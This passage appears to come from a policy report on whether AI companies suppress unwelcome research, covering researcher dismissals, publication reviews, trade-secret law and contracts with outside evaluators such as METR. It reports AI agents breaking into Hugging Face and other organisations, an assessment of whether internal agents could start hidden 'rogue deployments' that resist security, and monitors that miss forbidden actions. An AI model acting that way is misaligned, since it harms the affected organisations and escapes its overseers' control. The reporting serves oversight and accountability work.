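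Even if OpenAI is right about everything, the case shows that unwritten customs do little to protect researchers. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal for this, while Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The letter claims the three acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Such norms are hard to prove afterwards, and OpenAI decided for itself what they had been.

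When Anthropic agreed that autumn to give METR's staff access close to that of its own employees, it said its employees should share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. A similar written rule at OpenAI would have narrowed the argument to questions such as whether a particular message described an architecture. The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that nobody would have to guess what was allowed.

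Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is a second-hand account from someone with a stake in the dispute, but if it is true, the people who could confirm it would be afraid to. According to thezvi, nobody still at OpenAI had commented. They may have been frightened, or a lawyer may have told them not to comment.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and gave it until 13 November to answer. Their letter also raised an earlier complaint, which they took from The New York Times, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, two employees had reportedly warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives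 reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, executives were free to ignore the problem even though employees could raise it.

The researchers' worst fear for METR was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with it. Instead, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues that they give the assessors less access than Sam Altman promised in September.

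### Google DeepMind's papers and contracts

In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, delayed papers and left Gemini comparisons unreleased. One employee told the newspaper that the company had also blocked a paper exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because releasing it might look like a hostile response to a rival. A person close to DeepMind said that the changes saved researchers from working on papers the company would never approve, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

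The decision to block the ChatGPT paper makes it less likely that DeepMind simply hid whatever embarrassed Google. Managers may have wanted to avoid quarrels of any kind. But both decisions fail the earlier test of whether reviewers would have objected if the results had been different, and they kept both papers from readers. The newspaper's evidence comes from unnamed current and former staff, and none of the blocked drafts appears to have become public. Hundreds of published papers don't refute the staff's accounts, because a company could publish that many on protein folding and still hold back every unflattering comparison of chatbots.

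The evidence about DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism is stronger, because The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and two former employees spoke under their own names. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who left in October 2026 over Google's military work, says he formally raised the clause as a protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. He posted the clause on X on 21 October, and the same day Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned for similar reasons, told the BBC about hers.

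IBTimes UK reports that Liguori's interview led current staff to check their own contracts, and that dozens joined a discussion on an internal platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October, Google promised not to enforce the clause. Judging by Kirsch's account, nine days of publicity achieved more than weeks of going through the official channel. But Google said only that it had "recently" updated its terms for new hires, so it may have decided on that change before the protest.

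Google responded to critics by saying that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels. Those channels would help an employee who wants a product fixed more than one who thinks the public should know about a problem. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, a current employee told the Post that people speaking out is often the only way the public learns about harms.

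Kirsch and Liguori were objecting to military contracts, not trying to release research findings, and they spoke despite the clause. Their cases prove that the restriction existed, but we can't tell from them how many researchers with something to say about a product obeyed it.

### When companies published bad news about themselves

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack is probably the best evidence that company safeguards can hold when findings are unwelcome. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records. Their report revealed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. According to the Wall Street Journal, the report contributed to the first great national panic over AI safety, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly within days. OpenAI could have predicted at least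 some of this when it gave the investigators access.

OpenAI couldn't have kept the attack quiet for long, since Hugging Face was the victim. But hundreds of agents had taken part, and the evidence of how they worked together was mostly in OpenAI's own logs. The company deserves credit for letting outsiders read them, but it also limited the inquiry. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep third parties away from the company's intellectual property, and Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. The investigators themselves called their investigation "brief".

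OpenAI then dismissed Korbak that autumn. Whatever the real reason, his case shows that a company can release a damaging report without protecting the employee who helped outsiders write it. The researcher who wrote the dependence study would need to know about both the release and the dismissal before she agreed to help with an outside review.

Anthropic made a similar admission on 30 July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. This was embarrassing for a company that advertises its caution. But the organisations might have traced the breaches themselves, and after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic could expect reporters to ask whether its own models had done anything similar. In the earlier model, a high chance of exposure makes it worthwhile to publish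 even a damaging finding. Anthropic may also have thought it owed the public the truth. Its decision fits either explanation, so it is limited evidence of what Anthropic would do with a finding that nobody outside could discover.

The dependence effect would be such a finding. Three hacked organisations can examine their own systems, but a lonely user whose questionnaire score worsens cannot tell that the memory feature contributed, or that thousands of others have the same problem.

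It also matters which findings a company considers unwelcome. eWeek contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of white-collar work. An Anthropic study predicting heavy job losses would support his warnings and might even help the company politically. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, suggested as much when he accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. That accusation may be unfair, but alarming results aren't good evidence that researchers are independent when the results agree with their chief executive. A better test would be how Anthropic handles a finding that its safety training does little, or that Claude makes people more dependent than rival chatbots do.

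### Rules that companies changed in 2024

Two companies dropped restrictions on former staff in 2024 without a law or court order requiring it. OpenAI's restrictions were harsher. In May, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

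Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees it wouldn't take their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI its powers over that equity. The facts are unusually well established because the contracts became public and OpenAI admitted the terms existed. OpenAI's concessions left some questions open, including William Saunders's complaint about whether the company could still stop its critics from selling their shares.

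That July, after an accusation on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing the terms from its standard agreement, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

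Wiblin thinks pressure of this kind has worked remarkably well given how little effort people have put into it. He argues that companies give way partly because they fear losing staff and partly because many of their employees want to do the right thing. The 2024 cases support him, but in both, the companies acted after the terms had become public, and they changed a general rule about what former employees could say. A company can do that without releasing any finding, and perhaps without losing any customers. Wiblin is also mostly counting campaigns that people heard about. If Kirsch had stayed at Google and kept quiet, nobody outside would know that his formal disclosure in September had failed.

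### Why the known cases can't settle the dispute

A company's number of known scandals depends on three things. Let N be the number of papers it reviews, b the share it blocks because of what they found, and q the chance that the public learns of a blocked paper. The expected number of scandals is then

N × b × q

Outsiders see only the result. Suppose two companies each review 500 papers.

| | Company A | Company B |
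|---|---|---|
| Papers blocked because of their findings | 5 | 50 |
| Chance that the public learns of each | 40% | 4% |
| Expected scandals | 2 | 2 |

Company B suppresses ten times as much research, but the two look equally bad in the newspapers. Company B might have frightened its staff more effectively, or hired people who don't talk to reporters. If Company B frightened its staff a little more, q would fall to 2%, and the company would look better than Company A.

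This should make people cautious about comparing real companies. OpenAI appears in many of the known cases, and it may well treat its researchers worse than other developers do. But it has also employed many people who argue in public, and thezvi credits it with having tolerated this for years, so outsiders may hear about more of its disputes.

Journalists also have little reason to report on a paper that passes review without trouble. If the dependence study passed in nine days with two corrected footnotes, readers would see only a published paper. This lack of coverage makes companies look worse than they are, while undiscovered suppression makes them look better, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

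The formula also leaves out self-censorship, because N counts only papers that somebody wrote.

The evidence also depends on who chooses to speak. People who resign or lose their jobs have a reason to talk and may have a grievance, while the company may have a legal reason not to answer them in detail. Companies also choose which damaging findings to announce. One good example from either side can refute the claim that companies always bury bad news, or that they never punish the people who bring it, but no number of examples can show how often either happens.

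### Records that would help

No major AI developer is known to publish how many papers it reviews, changes or blocks. A company could release yearly totals without revealing much about its technology, but a single overall percentage could hide how it treats unfavourable results. Suppose it blocks 15 of 100 drafts with results unfavourable to the company and 12 of 400 with favourable or neutral ones. Those rates are 15% and 3%, but the overall rate is 5.4%. Someone who has no say in the review would have to sort the drafts into these groups beforehand, because reviewers could otherwise hide the difference by calling every paper they approved unfavourable.

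Even a gap like that could have an innocent cause, because unfavourable drafts may be more likely to describe a security weakness that the company hasn't yet fixed. To check, outsiders bound by confidentiality could read a random sample of the blocked drafts with the reviewers' comments and judge whether the stated reasons are justified. They should also compare the submitted and published versions of approved papers, since a company that always removed the paragraph about lonely users could report that it had blocked nothing. The company would also have to record how long each review took, so that it couldn't hide an indefinite delay by calling the decision pending.

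Records of drafts wouldn't include studies that researchers were afraid to propose. An independent body could survey current and former staff anonymously, asking whether they had dropped a subject in the past year because they expected trouble. The most frightened might not trust the promise of anonymity, so the survey would probably underestimate the problem, but it would still be more informative than relying on resignations to reveal it.

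Small numbers would still be a problem. Suppose a company produces 20 unfavourable papers in a year and blocks none. If it had a 14% chance of blocking each paper, independently of the others, it would have about a 5% chance of blocking none, because 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. So a perfect record over 20 papers can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the company would block one in eight. Pooling figures from several companies would give a more precise estimate, but the average could conceal the worst of them.

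## Trade secrets, security and competitiveness as objections to mandates

A law could make companies show outsiders the drafts they blocked. Companies would object that some drafts describe methods a rival would copy or weaknesses an attacker would use, and that foreign competitors would face no such law. These objections concern different harms, so a mandate written to avoid one can still be open to another.

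### What publication destroys

Trade-secret law covers much more than source code. In a 2025 lawsuit, xAI called its training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025), which is close to the legal test for a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, Lawfare, 2025) lists other things that might qualify, including a model's architecture, research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability.

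A patent holder publishes an invention and can still stop others from using it for about twenty years. The owner of a trade secret can sue an employee who steals it, but if a statute requires the secret to be published, anyone may use it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court treated this loss as complete even when the owner can still use the information, because its value as property lay in keeping it from competitors.

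Even a partial disclosure can reveal a trade secret. The tobacco companies in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) had tried to copy one another's brands in the laboratory. They could work out a product's chemical composition but not its recipe, and a list of ingredients in order of quantity would have made the recipe much easier to find. Chatbot companies face a similar risk. A rival can already talk to the chatbot for months and observe what it remembers. The rival may lack only an explanation of how the memory feature chooses what to bring up, which the dependence study contains.

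It's less clear whether the dependence result is a trade secret. The company benefits from hiding it mainly because customers don't know about it, whereas trade-secret law is supposed to protect a company from competitors. But a competitor could use the result to learn to limit memory for heavy users, without having to follow 20,000 people for six months. In the Monsanto case, both sides accepted that much of the company's health and safety data contained or related to trade secrets. A legislature that wants findings of harm published should therefore say so explicitly, because a company could plausibly claim that they are trade secrets under the general definition.

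If the researcher published the memory page without permission, the company could sue her. She would be less likely to go to prison, because the main federal crime of trade-secret theft requires intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter also lets her give a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official without liability under trade-secret law, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If her confidentiality agreement neither mentions this immunity nor refers to a policy that does, her employer can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from her.

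Section 1833(b) would help her only if she suspected a violation of the law, and making lonely people more dependent on a chatbot may be legal. If the company had told customers that its tests found no ill effects, she could report suspected consumer fraud and attach the whole study. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or scientific journals, or excuse her for breaking into files she had no right to open.

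### When a disclosure law takes property

The Fifth Amendment allows the American government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to disclose most of this data to the public and to rely on it when considering other companies' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that whether disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

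| Date of submission | What the law promised at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about this data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company had marked, and the EPA accepted, as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise and Monsanto wasn't adequately compensated |
| After 30 September 1978 | For new active ingredients, ten years of exclusive use; public access to most safety data | No |

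The Court held that the lower court had been wrong to block the law, since Monsanto could ask the government for compensation. It did not strike down part of the law, as Hattingh says it did. So a taking may make disclosure expensive without making it illegal. If a secret is worth billions of dollars, though, the expense might deter a legislature almost as much as a legal ban would.

Massachusetts lost a similar case in 2002. A 1996 law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of every brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Two of the three judges found a taking but disagreed about why. Judge Juan Torruella weighed how much the companies would lose, what they could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the state was taking. He objected mostly to the word "could", which let Massachusetts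 destroy very valuable trade secrets for only a possible benefit. He also noted that the companies had never challenged narrower laws in Texas and Minnesota. Texas received full ingredient lists but kept trade secrets confidential, while Minnesota made public only the use of a few named substances.

Torruella's opinion points to another risk for AI legislation. The EPA gave Monsanto a registration, with a period of exclusive use, in return for its data. Massachusetts offered tobacco companies only the chance to keep selling a legal product, and Torruella thought that wasn't enough. American AI developers generally don't need a licence to release a chatbot, so a state that demanded their secrets would resemble Massachusetts more than the EPA.

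A more recent case favours disclosure. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to explain large price increases and publishes what they report, but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that any use of this public-interest exception would be a taking, and lost. Even Judge Carlos Bea, who thought part of the law violated free speech, rejected the takings claim, because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained such an exception and companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling would leave drug manufacturers with no takings claim.

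xAI has made the same argument about AI. A California law known as AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data that trained their generative models, and it has no exception for trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary would reveal much. If xAI has invented an unusually efficient way to filter data, it can say that it filters its data without saying how. Hattingh thinks xAI's argument is better for models released before the law passed, because the law reaches back to 2022 and a company can't undo a release.

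On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge to the law continued. The judge found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, but Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not decide that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to *xAI v. Bonta*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

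These cases show fairly clearly how legislators can reduce the risk. They should announce the duty to disclose before companies create the information, and require publication only of what the public needs to know about a harm. If they want companies to disclose more, they can require them to send it to an official who must keep it confidential, which leaves the secret intact.

### How exceptions can empty a disclosure law

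The easiest way to avoid a takings claim is to let companies remove their trade secrets before they publish. Hattingh examined four state bills on catastrophic AI risk, as they stood in September 2025, and found that they allowed so much redaction that readers might learn very little from the published safety plans. The bills had no procedure for challenging a redaction. Even an honest company might have to remove something important. If it had invented a cheap way to test whether a model is dangerous, and any competitor could copy the test after hearing the basic idea, the company could lawfully redact its entire description of the test, and readers couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

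A less honest company could redact information that only arguably qualifies as a trade secret. Courts often decide whether it qualifies only after a dispute, so the company's own judgement stands until someone objects. Oregon's experience with drug manufacturers suggests how often companies would use such an exception. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. By December 2023, the total had passed 10,500, according to PhRMA. Many of these claims may be valid, since production costs can be real secrets, but the state had not disclosed any of the information they covered.

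Hattingh also worries that generous trade-secret exceptions in today's statutes would make disclosure harder to require later. If the statutes protect every trade secret, however dangerous the product, companies can say that they invested in reliance on that protection, and a court may treat a stricter law as a taking. *Stolfi* supports this reasoning, since Oregon's old public-interest exception helped the state win.

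Hattingh proposes that a company should lose the right to redact a trade secret if the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk or the company's precautions against it. The company would also send its redactions and reasons to the state attorney general. If the attorney general disagreed with a redaction, the company could argue its case or suggest another way to convey the same information, and would then publish a revised version.

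The dependence study wouldn't qualify under Hattingh's wording, but a legislature could apply the same procedure to serious harm to users. The company might then offer to call the memory feature "a personalisation feature" in the published results. That would disclose less about the product, but users wouldn't know which setting to turn off, so the attorney general should probably refuse.

Hattingh considers the public-interest exception the more important reform, even without a procedure for using it, because it would set companies' expectations. Oregon's exception has done that, but it hasn't yet given the public any information that a company wanted to withhold. The power to challenge redactions matters more to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot this year.

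### Evidence of risk that is also a secret

In the dependence study, a careful editor can separate the finding from the secret. Some research on advanced AI is harder to divide.

Suppose a company discovers a training method that makes its model much more capable but, as OpenAI's three dismissed researchers feared, causes it to write down less of its reasoning. Even if the company announced only that less of the model's reasoning is now readable, its rivals might infer that the trade-off is worthwhile and start looking for the method themselves.

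Or suppose the software monitoring a company's AI agents misses 12% of forbidden actions in a test. The percentage is good evidence of risk, but it means little unless readers know which actions the software missed, and publishing that list would reveal to competitors and attackers how the monitoring works.

An unreleased capability poses the same problem. If a model can do a month of a skilled scientist's work in a day, governments would want to know before its release, and competitors would learn that such a model is possible. METR treats such information as highly sensitive. Only the researchers directly involved know what an unreleased model can do, and even among themselves they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information by exclusion.

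If companies had to publish everything relevant to risk, they would sometimes lose a valuable secret, but letting them redact every secret would sometimes remove the evidence. A better solution is to let a qualified outsider read the unredacted material and publish a conclusion. METR's precautions against leaks make this more credible. By its own account, it runs mock interviews to teach new staff how to handle awkward questions, keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and has outside experts advise it on security. No organisation can guarantee that nobody will leak, but a company that already trusts METR with an unreleased model can't easily claim that outside review is impossible.

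METR tells its staff not to comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping comparisons between developers except in official communication. That is reasonable for an organisation that wants developers to keep inviting it in. But it means that if a company can block the official report, readers can't learn about the risk from interviews with the people who know most about it.

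### Findings that help attackers

Publishing a security weakness is dangerous because an attacker may need only one, and nobody can take the information back. Some weaknesses also can't be fixed quickly. Albergotti's 2024 Semafor article cites Berkeley researcher David Evan Harris, who argued that sophisticated attackers can download an openly released model and disable its safety features. Harris was objecting to the release of such models, but his point also applies to research about them. If a paper reveals a flaw in a model that thousands of people have downloaded, the developer can't fix their copies.

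This argument doesn't cover findings that only make the company look bad. A paper might embarrass the company by reporting that a model helped with a prohibited task in 8% of tests, and also help attackers by giving the exact wording that worked. A reviewer can check whether an objection is about security by asking if the company would still want the passage removed once it had fixed the weakness and other developers had checked their systems for it. If so, the company is probably protecting its reputation or a trade secret.

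The dependence study contains very little that security staff would need to remove. A swindler might learn from it that lonely people who use chatbots heavily are vulnerable, but swindlers have long targeted lonely people.

For a real weakness, the company could publish after a delay. Suppose attackers would find the flaw on their own at an average rate of r per day, and the company repairs it after T days. If the company keeps quiet until then, the expected number of days on which attackers know about the unrepaired flaw is

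T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Suppose attackers would take a year on average to find a security flaw, and the company needs 90 days to repair it. If the company keeps the flaw secret until it is repaired, users are exposed for about 10 days on average, compared with 90 days if the company publishes everything at once. But if secrecy removes the pressure to repair the flaw and the company takes two years, the average exposure rises to about 414 days. A fixed delay is therefore much safer than immediate publication, while secrecy with no deadline can be worse than either.

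The calculation assumes that the deadline makes the company fix the flaw in time. When no fix exists, the company could publish a summary of how serious the flaw is and which products have it, without explaining how to exploit it. Users could then stop relying on those products for sensitive work. But a company could describe a severe flaw as "an area for continued improvement", so someone outside the company should compare the summary with the full report.

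A regulator could order a repair and find out whether several companies have the same weakness, which no single company is likely to know. But a regulator that collects every developer's unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. In January 2024, intruders got into a US government system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although officials said they found no evidence of stolen data. A legislature can reduce this risk by having inspectors read the most dangerous details at the company and take away only their conclusions.

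These methods work best together. The regulator could receive a confidential report immediately, the public could get a summary within weeks, and the full paper could follow once the company has fixed the flaw or the deadline has passed. If the company wanted more time, it would need an outside party to agree.

### Costs, copying and foreign rivals

Companies that object to mandates on grounds of competitiveness usually argue that mandates cost money, that rivals copy what these companies publish, and that developers in other countries don't carry the same burden.

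A legislature can fairly easily address the cost of a mandate by exempting small companies. The smallest developer that the FRONTIER Act would audit spends about $333 million a year on AI. If the audit and related paperwork cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that developer's spending would rise by about 1.5%. The same expense could ruin a start-up with ten employees. Delay might cost the large company more than the paperwork, especially if it had to wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model. A requirement to publish a report alongside the release would avoid that wait.

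xAI claimed that enforcing AB 2013 would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries by the time Hattingh wrote about the case in January 2026, and both companies have continued to release new models. That makes xAI's prediction look exaggerated. It doesn't tell us much about the cost of a stricter law, since a high-level summary is one of the least demanding disclosures a legislature could require.

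Copying is a more serious concern. xAI also complained that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to its methods, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In a famous example of published work helping competitors, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. Albergotti quotes Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, as saying in 2024 that most of the largest AI companies were building on work from Google or academia. By then, Google was revealing little about how its Gemini models worked.

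Google paid for research that helped a competitor, so its later caution is understandable. But the transformer paper explained how to build something, while the dependence study reports what happened to people who used a product. If a rival copied anything from the study, it would probably be a limit on the memory feature, which would benefit users. In 2024, Anthropic told Semafor that it was committed to publishing all its safety research while holding back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. At least one leading developer therefore thought it could separate the two, though it would decide for itself how to classify doubtful papers.

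When a regulator needs the methods too, the pesticide law offers a possible compromise. It gave Monsanto ten years of exclusive use of its data on new active ingredients, and competitors had to offer payment if they relied on other data within fifteen years of its submission. The Supreme Court noted that Monsanto kept expanding its research after these rules took effect. This is modest evidence that disclosure needn't discourage investment, since it concerns one company that received valuable protection in return. The compromise would be difficult to copy in AI. The EPA could refuse to consider a competitor's application, but companies don't have to apply to sell a chatbot, and it would be hard to prove that a rival had used a published training method. Delaying publication so the company could file a patent first might help with some inventions.

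The international version of the objection is strongest for these methods. If an American company has to publish an important training technique, a Chinese developer can use it without giving anything back. Donald Trump's administration has cited competition with other countries in opposing what it considers excessive regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the same order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The administration therefore objected more to differing state rules than to all forms of disclosure.

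Some Chinese developers voluntarily publish a lot about their work. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download, along with a paper on how it was trained, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September. This counts against the claim that publishing methods always puts a developer at a disadvantage. Still, a company trying to catch up gains more from publicity, and has fewer secrets to lose, than the market leader. DeepSeek's choice is also weak evidence of how it would treat a finding that its products harmed people. Anyone can download and test the model, but the release doesn't include chat logs or internal studies of users.

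Much of the competitive disadvantage disappears if a law binds every company that sells in a market, wherever it is based. California's AB 2013 covers developers who offer generative AI to Californians, so a Chinese company selling its chatbot there would have to publish the same kind of training data summary as OpenAI. A similar rule could require developers to disclose findings of harm.

But a publication duty that applies equally to every company can still affect them differently. Suppose the market leader has a training method worth $2 billion, and a smaller competitor has one worth $50 million. If both must publish, the smaller company gains far more than it loses. A foreign developer that doesn't sell in the market can read both papers and publish nothing. People in the market may still download a model it releases online, even if it has no office or bank account there that a regulator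 could reach. This is a reason not to require companies to publish valuable methods when showing them to a confidential reader would be enough, though it doesn't justify hiding harmful effects on users.

### Which objections apply to which mandates

The entries in the table apply to a well-drafted version of each mandate. Most of the strong objections are to full publication. Confidential review avoids much of the damage, but someone still has to pay for it and protect the information.

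| Mandate | Trade secrets | Security | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish full reports, including methods | Strong: destroys the secret and may require compensation | Strong while a weakness remains unrepaired | Strong: rivals anywhere can copy the methods |
| Publish findings without methods | Usually weak, unless the finding gives away the method | Moderate: may tell attackers where to look | Moderate: customers may leave, but less so if every seller has the same duty |
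| Employee's right to publish after a confidentiality check | Weak if an outsider settles disputes about redactions | Weak if dangerous details can wait for a repair | Moderate, for the same reason as published findings |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Weak unless the regulator leaks or later publishes it | Moderate: collects weaknesses in one place | Weak: mainly the cost of preparing it |
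| Outside review under a duty of confidentiality | Weak, though more people know the secret | Moderate: gives more people access to sensitive systems | Weak to moderate: cost, and delay if a release must wait |
| Safe harbour for outside testers | Weak: testers mostly see what customers can see | Moderate: testing can resemble an attack | Weak: little cost to the company |

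## Outside evaluators with publication rights agreed by contract

An outside reviewer can read a company's secrets without publishing them, but the two sides have to agree on what the reviewer may make public. In 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators began writing such agreements into contracts. This compromise between company safeguards and legal mandates advanced further that year than any other. The company still decides whether to invite reviewers, but once it signs a contract, it can't change their publication rights without their consent, whereas it could change a policy for its own staff unilaterally.

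METR, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is a party to the best-known of these agreements. It had no comparable rights in its early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns against thinking that METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it had tested them informally, under non-disclosure agreements, and hadn't provided meaningful oversight. By late 2025, METR was publishing reviews of companies' own risk reports and could comment on what a company had left out. METR (2025) read both the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models and judged the redactions justified on balance.

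### A report that no company could veto

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, read the model's unedited chains of thought and see unpublished information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very resistant to security measures.

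METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which none of the companies had a right to approve. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments. This was progress from some earlier contracts, under which METR had needed approval for the whole report.

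But a company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. If 20 of 100 developers had a serious problem and 10 of those 20 left unnoticed, 10 of the remaining 90 would have one, and readers would see a rate of about 11% instead of 20%. If METR could name the companies that left, readers could ask them why. METR says it offered the silent exit partly to keep good relations with the companies. Some of them might also have refused to take part without it.

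The report opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. METR alone decided what counted as important. It acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't mention these removals individually.

METR also says it objected only to redactions that seemed fairly serious, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary care, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, since a regulator deciding where to look first would want to know which of the four companies was worst. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

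### The pledges of September and the talks that followed

The Hugging Face investigation that summer was less orderly. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters reports that they spent six there over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsh report would deter companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

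On 12 September, about two weeks after that report appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". It added that the company and the assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. The White House accord later that month also endorsed independent evaluation but didn't say how the reviews should work.

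Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They demand independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Each demand depends on the others. Control over the findings would have been of limited use to the Hugging Face investigators if they had never received the missing transcripts. An evaluator with full access and control might still hold back if the company could retaliate by cutting off that access.

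Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in negotiations than in their pledges. Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

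Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it already knew that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

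Neither reply quite contradicts Reuters's sources. Anthropic disputed only that the description applied to all of its talks, and a company that doesn't approve the full text may still control the most important paragraphs. The contract that Reuters saw had a consent rule for confidential information. Such a rule is normal for a consultant, but nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so the rule can come close to giving the company a veto over the report.

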